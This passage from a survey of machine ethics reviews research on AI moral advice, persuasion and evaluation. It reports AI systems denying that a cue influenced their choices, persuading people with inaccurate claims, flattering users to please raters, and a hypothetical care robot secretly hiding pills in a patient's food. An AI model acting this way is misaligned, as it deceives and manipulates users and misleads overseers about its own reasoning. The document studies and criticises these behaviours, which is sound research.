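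Groups of models can also develop shared conventions and collective biases, as Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). Keshmirian and colleagues cite other work in which models shifted their answers towards those of their peers. A convention that develops this way isn't necessarily good. Hospital agents might start sending whole records when a colleague needs only a blood type, because other agents do. Singh notes that research on emerging norms has mostly dealt with simple ones, such as which side of the road to drive on, and it would be harder for agents to develop norms with conditions and penalties by themselves. The hospital would probably have to write down these more complex norms.

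### Speed, minorities and manipulation

An agent can apply an existing norm almost instantly, just as the self-driving car applies its averaged model of voters. Discussion is far slower. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for human mediators, but participants still spent about 15 minutes on each question. Discussion is therefore better suited to writing the hospital's rules than to deciding what a nurse should do in an emergency.

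A norm can protect a minority more firmly than a vote can. If the hospital needs a patient's consent to share his record, he can refuse even when everyone else wants it shared. The protection lasts only as long as the norm does, so it depends on who can change the norm. If the staff could abolish the consent rule by majority vote, patients would be little better off than under voting. A secondary rule that also required the agreement of patients' representatives would stop the staff from abolishing it alone.

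The evidence on how the Habermas Machine treats minority opinions is mixed. Tessler and colleagues say that its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than their share. Averaging voters' models, by contrast, gave minorities less than their share. The Harvard summary, however, reports that the machine presented the majority's position better than human mediators did, but included the minority's no better.

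The machine's voting rule uses rankings partly to limit exaggeration. Suppose three people score two drafts out of 10.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Bob | 6 | 5 |
| Carol, honest | 4 | 5 |
| Carol, exaggerating | 0 | 10 |

If the machine added up scores, A would win by 16 to 15 when Carol is honest, and B would win by 20 to 12 when she exaggerates. With rankings, A wins two to one either way. Carol could still try to influence the result through her critique, because the machine predicts her ranking from what she writes. If critiques can give a minority extra weight, she may gain by writing one that is harsher than her real opinion. A nurse with a grudge could also abuse the norms by filing false complaints or giving unfair ratings, so the hospital has to investigate before it punishes anyone.

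Whoever runs the discussion has more opportunity to steer it than any participant. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, goal and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants in the Habermas Machine cannot interact with each other directly. If its drafts left out an argument that several participants had made, they would have no easy way to find out.

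## Systems that advise, persuade and respond to people

A machine that talks to one person can steer that person, just as a mediator can steer a group by leaving out an argument. Reaching the correct verdict is therefore not enough. If the pill robot tells its patient that his heart drug is a vitamin, it takes the decision away from him, even if he should take the drug. If it tells him that his daughter will never forgive him for dying, he will find it harder to think.

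### Three requirements from research ethics

Scientists who experiment on people face a similar problem. Yu and colleagues pass on a suggestion that builders start from the Belmont Report, an American document of 1978 on the ethics of research with human subjects. Applied to machines that influence behaviour, it gives three requirements:

- People must keep their autonomy, so that they can exercise free will when they deal with the technology.
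- The benefits must outweigh the risks.
- The benefits and risks must fall fairly on the users, without discrimination by race, gender or religion.

A university tutoring system might steer weaker students towards easier courses. Whether this respects their autonomy depends on how the system does it. If it shows a student both the easier and the harder course, along with its prediction of how she will do, she still decides for herself. If it leaves the harder course off her list, she doesn't know she could have chosen it.

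The other two requirements need numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose the system steers 200 students away from a hard statistics course. Half of them took the entrance test in a second language, so their scores understate their ability. Suppose also that missing the course when they would have passed is twice as bad for students as taking it and failing.

| Students steered away | Would have failed | Would have passed | Net benefit |
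|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tested in their first language | 80 | 20 | 80 − 40 = +40 |
| 100 tested in a second language | 55 | 45 | 55 − 90 = −35 |
| All 200 | 135 | 65 | +5 |

The system narrowly passes the test of benefit over risk but fails the test of fairness, even though it did not use anyone's race or religion. The overall result also depends on a guess about how bad a lost pass is compared with a failure. If a lost pass were three times as bad, steering would do more harm than good. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring benefits and risks remains an open problem.

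Giving students more say could reduce the harm. If the system explained that second-language scores tend to be too low, students who thought their chances were better could ignore it. But a student who would have passed might lose heart on reading a computer's prediction that she will fail.

### What a voice on the footbridge may say

The autonomy requirement leaves open which forms of persuasion are acceptable. In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) put this question to 124 psychology students in northern Italy. In one scenario, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man called Alex is standing on a footbridge beside a very large stranger whose body would stop the trolley. A voice on the intercom tells Alex to push the stranger. Some students read that the voice belonged to the stationmaster, and the others that it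 belonged to an intelligent surveillance system.

Each student judged four messages in three scenarios. These were the footbridge, a version where Alex only has to divert the trolley, and a catastrophic version where pushing the man prevents an epidemic that would kill half the world.

| Strategy | What the voice tells Alex on the footbridge | Acceptable, all scenarios | Acceptable, footbridge (the two persuader groups) |
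|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The man will die but the five will live | 57% | 38% and 49% |
| Lie | The man's weight will trigger an automatic brake, and he can't die from this height | 55% | 41% and 40% |
| Positive emotion | The argument, plus a promise that Alex will be a hero | 37% | 33% and 38% |
| Negative emotion | The argument, plus a warning of lifelong guilt | 24% | 20% and 24% |

The researchers asked only whether it was morally acceptable for the speaker to use those words, so these figures don't show which messages persuade people, contrary to Yu and colleagues' summary.

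Surprisingly, lying did as well as honest argument. In *Ethical Dilemmas for Adaptive Persuasion Systems* (2016), Stock, Guerini and Pianesi suggested that a liar takes on the responsibility, since Alex doesn't know that he is about to kill someone. This is plausible, but they did not ask the students about responsibility. The students were also judging a lie told to Alex to save five lives. A patient who discovers that his vitamin was a heart drug might be less forgiving. Acceptance was lowest for the footbridge case (35%, against 47% for diverting the trolley), so some students may have objected more to the push than to the words used to persuade Alex.

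The students did not judge the machine significantly differently from the stationmaster, but only the first study made this comparison, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. In a second study of 237 Americans, 81% agreed that persuasion by a machine is morally unacceptable, yet this attitude had no influence on how they judged the particular messages. Stock and colleagues find this encouraging for people building persuasive systems. Extending that conclusion to a tutoring system seems too optimistic, because respondents might accept a machine that shouts to save five lives and still object to one that nudges them about courses.

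They also sorted the Americans into three groups: 33% saw no moral value in persuasion by machines, 38% were neutral about it and relatively tolerant of lies, and 29% were favourable and preferred plain argument. Stock and colleagues hope that systems will adapt their strategy to the person. They give the example of a doctor who would find it unacceptable for a machine to play on her emotions about her lifestyle but would welcome new medical evidence. Adapting is considerate in her case, but a machine that lied to people because their profiles suggested that they tolerate lies would violate their autonomy, since tolerating lies in a questionnaire isn't consent to being deceived.

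Stock and colleagues cite research showing that a strategy for influencing people is less likely to succeed if they know its aims and effects. A university that wants fewer failures therefore has a reason not to tell students how its tutor steers them. But if a strategy works only on students who don't know about it, there is good reason to doubt that it leaves them free to choose.

### Simulated shame and reproach

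Machines can also respond to people with something like emotion. *Coping with Moral Emotions* (Battaglino and Damiano, 2015) sketches an agent with goals and moral values, each with its own importance. An "emotion" here is a condition the program detects, followed by a change in those goals or values. The rules adapt Ira Roseman's psychological theory of how people cope with bad feelings.

| Emotion | When it arises | What the agent does |
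|---|---|---|
| Shame | Its own action threatens one of its values | Lowers the priority of that value and continues its plan |
| Reproach | Another agent's action threatens one of its values | Adopts the goal of increasing its social distance from that agent |
| Remorse | Its own action threatens a value and makes one of its goals fail | Adopts the goals of restoring both |
| Anger | Another agent's action threatens a value and makes one of its goals fail | Adopts the goals of increasing social distance and restoring the failed goal |

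In Yu and colleagues' summary, shame lowers the priority of the *action*, which would make it work like a conscience. The original rule instead lowers the importance of the value that the action violated, so the robot becomes more willing to violate it again. Suppose the pill robot gives honesty an importance of 6 and the patient's heart an importance of 8, so it hides the pill in his food. Shame then lowers honesty to 4. The following week, the robot would deceive him again to relieve a headache, which has an importance of only 5.

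The rule for remorse would repair the damage, but it applies only if a goal has also failed. If the patient tastes the hidden pill and refuses all further medicine, the robot feels remorse and tries to restore honesty. If the pill goes down unnoticed, the robot feels shame instead, so every successful lie would make it care less about honesty. People do sometimes play down a value they have just violated, so the shame rule might suit a character in a training game, but the designer of a care robot should make every violation trigger the repair. *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, by Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, presents an earlier model from the same group that comes closer to this, because a threat to a value adds the goal of re-establishing it.

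Yu and colleagues give reduced trust as an example of how reproach increases social distance, but Battaglino and Damiano don't mention trust. In their version, the agent acts to signal that somebody has violated a value. A robot could usefully do this if a nurse told it to lie, but avoiding that nurse would be less useful if no other nurse were on the ward. Battaglino and Damiano concede that their model doesn't take the agent's social relations into account.

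The model shows that a programmer can write such reactions as explicit rules, though lowering a number is not the same as feeling ashamed. Battaglino and Damiano left a practical implementation and its evaluation to future work, so they give no evidence that the rules improve an agent's conduct or that people respond well to them.

### Inconsistent advice

Language models now give moral advice to anyone who asks. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether to sacrifice one person to save five, wording the question in various ways. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side, recruited 1,851 US residents, and showed each person one answer with either the footbridge or the switch version of the dilemma.

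The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge dilemma it changed which side the majority took. It had almost the same effect whether participants read that it came from ChatGPT or from a "moral advisor". 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgments they said they would have made also leaned towards the advice they had seen. Because the advice was randomly assigned, many of them must have underestimated its influence.

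Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. People who pay less attention may be harder to sway. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, later reported two studies with 1,925 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

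*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to shift their judgments towards the AI's advice.

Later models have also been inconsistent. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". If the bias is strong enough, a nurse who asks "Should I report my colleague?" and one who asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" could both hear "no", and neither could tell from the answer that the wording had produced it.

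### Advice that people rate highly

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of *The Ethicist*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

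People's ratings of moral evaluations may reward good writing as much as good judgment. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 Americans moral evaluations without naming the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those of undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style.

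Style may not fully explain why people rate a model's advice highly. Knowledge at Wharton describes a smaller comparison with Appiah's column in which GPT-4 received a sample of his writing to imitate. Eighteen academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 online participants judged answers to 20 questions without knowing who had written them. All three groups rated the advice highly, and those who saw both versions couldn't tell GPT-4's answers from Appiah's.

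None of these studies shows that the advice was right, or that it would be the same if the question were phrased differently. A high rating may even make bad advice more harmful, if it means people are more willing to act on it.

### Persuasion by volume

The people in these studies read one prepared answer, whereas a model in a conversation can respond to every objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 persuade people compared with skilled humans. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine.

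Three of the experiments dealt with British policy questions. The table shows how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
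| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the questions, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 7 pence.

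The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

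This undermines the neat distinction between argument and lying in the footbridge study, where everyone knew which message was false. A patient who receives 37 claims about his heart drug can't check them all, so he may agree to take it because of mistakes that neither he nor the robot's designer knows about.

A designer could limit the length and speed of the messages. That would give the patient more time to respond, but also less information. People who talked to the slowed-down AI felt they had learned less, by about 12 points out of 100. Checking the robot's claims before it makes them would protect the patient without this drawback, though it takes more work.

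When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared by four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about political opinions, but less so about a student's choice of course, which she may be unable to reverse by the time she changes her mind.

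The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers about policy and charity, so the results don't transfer directly to moral dilemmas or to a robot that a patient sees every morning. The patient might trust the robot more than he would trust a stranger, or he might have learned to ignore it.

### Pleasing the user and doing the user's dirty work

An adviser can also fail by agreeing too readily. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister over their father's care. The chatbot has only his account, and a verdict in his favor might even follow from it. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, and users prefer to hear that they were right, the training will reward taking his side. A bad answer also harms his sister, but she doesn't rate it. The fairness requirement, as Yu and colleagues word it, covers distribution among the *users*, so it would leave her out. A better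 adviser would ask him how she would describe the quarrel.

A related risk is that people who delegate to a machine can benefit from deceit they didn't ask for. A care home manager who would never order a robot to deceive patients might tell it to "get the number of refusals down", and the robot might then hide pills in food. The builder could make this harder by requiring her to approve each method the robot may use. She could still approve hiding the pills, but only knowingly.

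### Whether advice replaces reflection

Some philosophers hope that artificial advisers will improve people's moral thinking, for instance by pointing out biases or asking Socratic questions. Others fear that users will lose the habit of judging for themselves. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, argue that who is right depends on how advice changes minds. People who defer accept a conclusion because the adviser gave it, while those who weigh the reasons accept it because the reasons convince them, and can then use those reasons elsewhere. Deferring to a physicist about states of matter is sensible, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest said so.

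Landes and colleagues studied how persuasive AI advice is in everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but advice attributed to an AI was just as persuasive. In the second, participants interacted with a real language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice beforehand. The quality of this earlier advice made no difference to how persuasive the model was later. In the third, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

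Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. The third study is the best evidence for this, but its result has another explanation. In an everyday dilemma, such as whether to go out of one's way to pick up litter, people can easily think of the reasons themselves. A bare recommendation might prompt them to do so, and the model's reasons would then add little. The second study is harder to explain away, since someone who defers sensibly should pay attention to whether the adviser has given nonsensical answers before.

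People who care mainly about outcomes may not mind deference if the adviser is reliable. For a nurse with ten seconds to decide, following good advice is better than reasoning slowly towards a bad decision. But the contradictory answers about trolleys give reason to doubt that the adviser is reliable. Deference also leaves the nurse no better prepared for when the system is down. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a related point by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that AI can more easily help people act as if they were more intelligent than enhance their thinking.

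The evidence so far gives more support to the worry that advisers will replace people's own reflection than to the hope that they will improve it, but these experiments measured what people concluded while they could see the advice. To find out whether advice improves reflection, researchers would have to let people use an adviser for some weeks and then give them new dilemmas to judge alone.

Better design could help. Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should ideally present arguments on both sides and users should learn to ask for alternative arguments. A stricter version would have the nurse enter her own judgment and reasons first. The system would then reply with the strongest consideration she had left out, and give its own verdict only if she asked.

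## Testing whether a system's moral judgment is sound

People may rate a system's moral advice highly, or act on it, even if it isn't sound, so builders need other ways to check it. Until recently, few did so thoroughly. Over half of the papers in the 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as working through an example or reporting that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about evenly between tests, which compare a system's answers with some standard, and formal proofs. Only the voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues had both.

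A test can take its standard from the public, from experts (GenEth used a panel of them) or from the law, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find problems with all three. The public can be wrong, as when most people in much of the world accepted slavery. Experts disagree about basic questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, so a robot that lied to its patient might break no law. More recent tests drop the outside standard and check whether a system's verdicts stay the same when only irrelevant details change, or whether its reasons are good.

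| Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts or the public | The verdicts match theirs on the cases tested | Whether those people are right |
| Formal proof | The program follows its stated priorities in every situation in the model | Whether the priorities and the model are right |
| Stability under irrelevant changes | Wording and pressure don't decide the verdict | Whether the stable verdict is any good |
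| Quality of reasons | The system can name relevant considerations | Whether they produced the verdict |

### Proving that a robot follows its priorities

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked on proofs for machines such as unmanned vehicles in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). According to *Formal Raising* (2026), their agent ranks its plans by ethical principles, and verification can prove that the agent selects the most ethical plan under a specified policy.

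The pill robot can illustrate such a proof. Suppose its designer ranks three wrongs, giving deceiving a patient a severity of 3, leaving him in serious danger 2, and going behind his back 1. Let *w*(*p*) be the severity of the worst wrong that plan *p* involves, or 0 if it involves none. The property to prove is

□ ∀*p* ∀*q* (chosen(*p*) ∧ available(*q*) → *w*(*p*) ≤ *w*(*q*))

The formula means that whenever the robot has chosen plan *p* and plan *q* was also available, *p*'s worst wrong is no more severe than *q*'s. The box means "at every moment".

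A *model checker* is a program that goes through every situation the robot's decision program can reach, looking for one that breaks the property. If the robot's choice depends on five yes/no facts (whether the patient has refused, is competent, is in serious danger, has heard the explanation, and has a doctor who can be reached), there are at most 32 combinations. Suppose the programmer told the robot to explain, then call the doctor, then hide the pill, assuming that a doctor would always answer. When nobody answers, the robot hides the pill (severity 3) even though it could accept the refusal (severity 2). The model checker would report this case, which a tester with twenty sample patients could easily miss.

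The proof does not show that the ranking is right. If the designer had ranked danger above deceit, hiding the pill would satisfy the property. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that this approach assumes a correct and widely accepted specification. The proof also concerns what the robot believes, so it would still hold if the robot misheard "not yet" as "no".

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that verifying a complete, complex system is probably unrealistic, and that procedures for learning new ethical principles are especially hard to verify. Engineers can reduce this problem by verifying a smaller part of the system. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield did this for a "governor", which predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the less ethical options. A care home could similarly let a language model propose actions and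 prove only that the governor never lets the model hide a pill.

Newer work also verifies requirements on behaviour over time. *Formal Raising* describes a logic by Priya and Rao for such requirements. They applied it to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. For the pill robot, one such requirement would be that a refusal of the heart drug always leads to a call to the doctor within an hour.

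### Larger models and public opinion

For language models themselves, researchers have to rely on samples of behaviour. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most received 10,000 scenarios, while those that reason at length before answering received 5,000. He calculated how much each of the nine factors, such as age and species, affected each model's choices, and measured how far these effects were from the effects on human choices.

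If a model differed from people by 0.3 on age and 0.4 on obeying the law, and matched them on everything else, its distance from them would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Across all the models, distance was roughly proportional to size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large as the one in this example should therefore be about 21% closer, at 0.4, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance (on logarithmic scales). Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people.

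Closeness to these human averages is a poor measure of sound judgment. Moral Machine users asked on the website's sliders for social status to be ignored, but their forced choices depended on it. Takemoto measured distance from the forced choices, so a model that ignored status would score as further from users even though it did what they asked for.

### Pushing a model in both directions

A single measurement of a model's preferences can also mislead, because adding a sentence to the question may change the model's answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the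 same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group. They tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without reasoning, and repeated the audit on a benchmark of social stereotypes and one of everyday dilemmas.

On average, a cue shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points in the rescue task, 17.7 on the stereotypes and 12.3 on the everyday dilemmas. Asking again without a cue changed the results by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose an option 47% of the time without a cue, but 2% or 95% of the time after one sentence about what a helpful assistant would do, depending on which option the sentence favored.

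Testing a model with cues in each direction also reveals biases that don't show up when the question is asked without a cue. Suppose a model saves left-handed and right-handed people equally often. A cue favoring the left-handed raises their share to 60%, but the same cue favoring the right-handed raises theirs to 80%. Blandfort and colleagues measure these shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a group. The shifts here are 0.41 and 1.39, so the cue has a much larger effect when it favors the right-handed. About 40% of the apparently neutral results in the rescue task and on the stereotypes had a significant imbalance of this kind.

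Some cues backfired. In the rescue task, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. The researchers then asked two of the models whether anything in the question was meant to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. This figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, since DeepSeek had few backfires and usually said the cue had affected it. Reasoning made models less sensitive to emotional appeals and users' preferences, but much more sensitive to examples of earlier choices.

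A shift is not always a fault, since a model with no other information might reasonably give some weight to a survey of what people prefer. It is harder to defend a model that moves away from what the survey favours and then denies that the survey affected it.

### Whether the reasons match the choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons directly with their choices. They collected over 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. They placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults.

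The models' reasons and choices mostly corresponded, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of lower stages. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason.

The gap is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice. Someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so the choice alone doesn't indicate a stage. Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that they repeat a learned style, but a person who applied the same principles everywhere would also be consistent. A more direct test would be to alter the fact a model cites as its reason and check whether its choice changes.

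### From verdicts to competence

Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether models have moral competence, the capacity to reach acceptable verdicts for morally relevant reasons. They describe three problems that testers face.

The most basic problem is imitation. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* summarises it, a model may copy the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. For example, a model trained on hundreds of discussions of patients refusing treatment can produce the usual paragraph about autonomy. Testers therefore need cases that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

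Many considerations also interact. The danger of missing a dose is normally a reason to press the patient to take it, but it may be a much weaker reason if he is dying and wants to stop treatment. Changing one fact at a time would miss this, so with three yes/no facts, a tester has to try all eight combinations.

Finally, standards differ between places, and more than one may be reasonable. One care home might call the family after two refusals, and another only with the patient's permission. A test with a single correct answer would fail a robot in one of these homes, so testers should accept a range of answers and check that the robot follows its own home's standard.

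Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had already divided moral competence into five abilities, which for the robot would be:

- identifying the relevant features, such as the refusal and the danger
- judging how important each one is
- explaining why it matters
- combining the reasons into an overall judgment
- recognising what else it needs to know, such as whether the patient has already had a dose

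In one study of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published moral scenarios. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five abilities tested, and GPT-4o did better on four of them. Its estimated chance of beating a human answer at identifying features was 58%.

Published scenarios make it easier to identify morally relevant features, because their writers have already removed most of what doesn't matter. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and with irrelevant details mixed in. When 586 people judged the answers, three models did worse than humans at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 41% chance of beating a human answer. Professional philosophers did no better than other people.

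The drop is real but modest. The human standard was higher than it sounds, because the researchers picked the best of several people's answers to each scenario but counted each model's first answer. The new scenarios were also unlikely to have been in the models' training data, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole drop.

### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

A larger test of newer models gave a more favourable result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 scenarios. They then added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation, and asked again. A model that recognises what matters should list much the same features both times.

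To compare the lists, the researchers turned each feature into a vector of numbers representing its meaning. They matched each feature with the most similar one on the other list and averaged the similarities. The models' averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated scenarios scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The content of the features apparently stayed the same even though their number often changed. A much weaker model scored close to the level for unrelated scenarios in several conditions, so the measure can detect failures.

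An average similarity score may still miss a serious omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of a patient's refusal of treatment. After someone adds a story about the patient's holiday, the model lists the features again but leaves out the fact that he is competent. The other seven features still have matches with a similarity of 0.87, while the closest match for his competence scores 0.55. The average is 0.83, a normal result, although the missing fact could reverse the verdict.

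Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that listed "harm, fairness and respect" for every case would be perfectly stable. They also relied on earlier research for the finding that models do well on scenarios without distractions. Their result therefore doesn't overturn the 2025 result, which came from asking people whose list was better.

### Whether the benchmarks are too harsh

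Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that some tests have made models look worse than they are. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote a marking guide for each dilemma, listing points that a good analysis should make. Leading models scored only about 70% when they wrote ordinary answers. But those answers were essays, and a good essay leaves out some of the points that a philosopher would put in a list.

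Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write marking guides too. On 100 dilemmas, the guides by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The models also made points the philosophers had missed.

Some of the philosophers' criteria were also narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed, for instance because a single criterion combined several demands. GPT-5.4 rewrote 44% of the criteria to make them more general, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

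The comparison of marking guides is good evidence that models know most of the relevant considerations, and that low essay scores don't mean they lack this knowledge. The rewriting is weaker evidence, because making a criterion more general usually makes it easier to meet, and both models that did the rewriting were among those that gained. The scores also barely separate strong models from weak ones. The guide by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, so either small models are surprisingly good at moral analysis or a long enough list will cover most points anyone could think of.

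Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and accept that models may still fail when they have to find out for themselves what matters. A model could also list every consideration and still choose differently each time.

### Coherence before content

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, from September 2026, tests for this problem without deciding which choice is right. The researchers put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, an agent monitoring a factory finds a chemical leak, but it has been told to wait for a legal review. They described each situation in five wordings and five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times. In further runs, they added information that made everyone concerned agree on one option.

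They then scored each model on four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the pill robot, with invented results for how often it calls the doctor.

| Condition | How the score works | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Falls as the results for different wordings spread out | Standard deviation of 20 points between wordings at every level | 0.63 |
| Monotonicity | Net change as danger rises, divided by all movement up and down, with a correction for chance | 10%, 30%, 20%, 60%, 80% | 0.84 |
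| Decisiveness | 1 − 4 × the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate at each level | The same five rates | 0.31 |
| Pareto viability | 2 × the share of correct choices − 1, when everyone agrees | 85% correct | 0.70 |

The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four condition scores, which is 0.58 here. A robot that always called the doctor would get full marks on the first three conditions. But it would call even when everyone agreed that it shouldn't. If such cases made up half of the clear cases, the robot would score 0 on the last condition and therefore 0 overall.

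No model met all four conditions in all three tasks, and average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. In the worst case, rewording changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an option by 99 percentage points. Success in one task didn't predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 when a customer asked a financial company's agent about its data policy.

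The researchers suggest that such agents aren't yet the kind of system that can be aligned with human values. Three tasks with two options each are too few to support that conclusion, especially since several models scored almost perfectly on the leak task. The results better support testing a system in the job it will do. A high score is also no evidence that the policy is decent, since a robot that deceived patients whenever their families hadn't objected could be perfectly coherent. Decisiveness isn't always a virtue either, and a system that deliberately drew lots between two patients with equal claims would score 0 on it.

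### A test plan for the refused-medicine robot

Suppose a language model turns the nurses' notes into a description of the case, and a logic program then applies the home's ranked priorities. The most basic tests, which take the least effort, come first, because it makes little sense to ask a panel about a robot that overlooks refusals. The thresholds are suggestions, and the home should set its own before it sees any results.

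| Step | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the priorities | Run a model checker on the logic program | One situation in which it chooses a worse plan than it had to |
| 2. Check what it notices | Give it 300 new sets of notes with the important facts buried among irrelevant ones | One missed fact that changes the verdict |
| 3. Reword and push | Use five wordings of each case, then add pleas from relatives for and against pressing the patient | A wording or plea without new information changes how often it presses him by more than 10 points |
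| 4. Change what matters | Raise the danger in five steps, then have the doctor cancel the drug | It seeks help less often as danger rises, or keeps pressing after the cancellation |
| 5. Check its reasons | Remove the fact it gives as decisive | The verdict stays the same although nothing else supports it |
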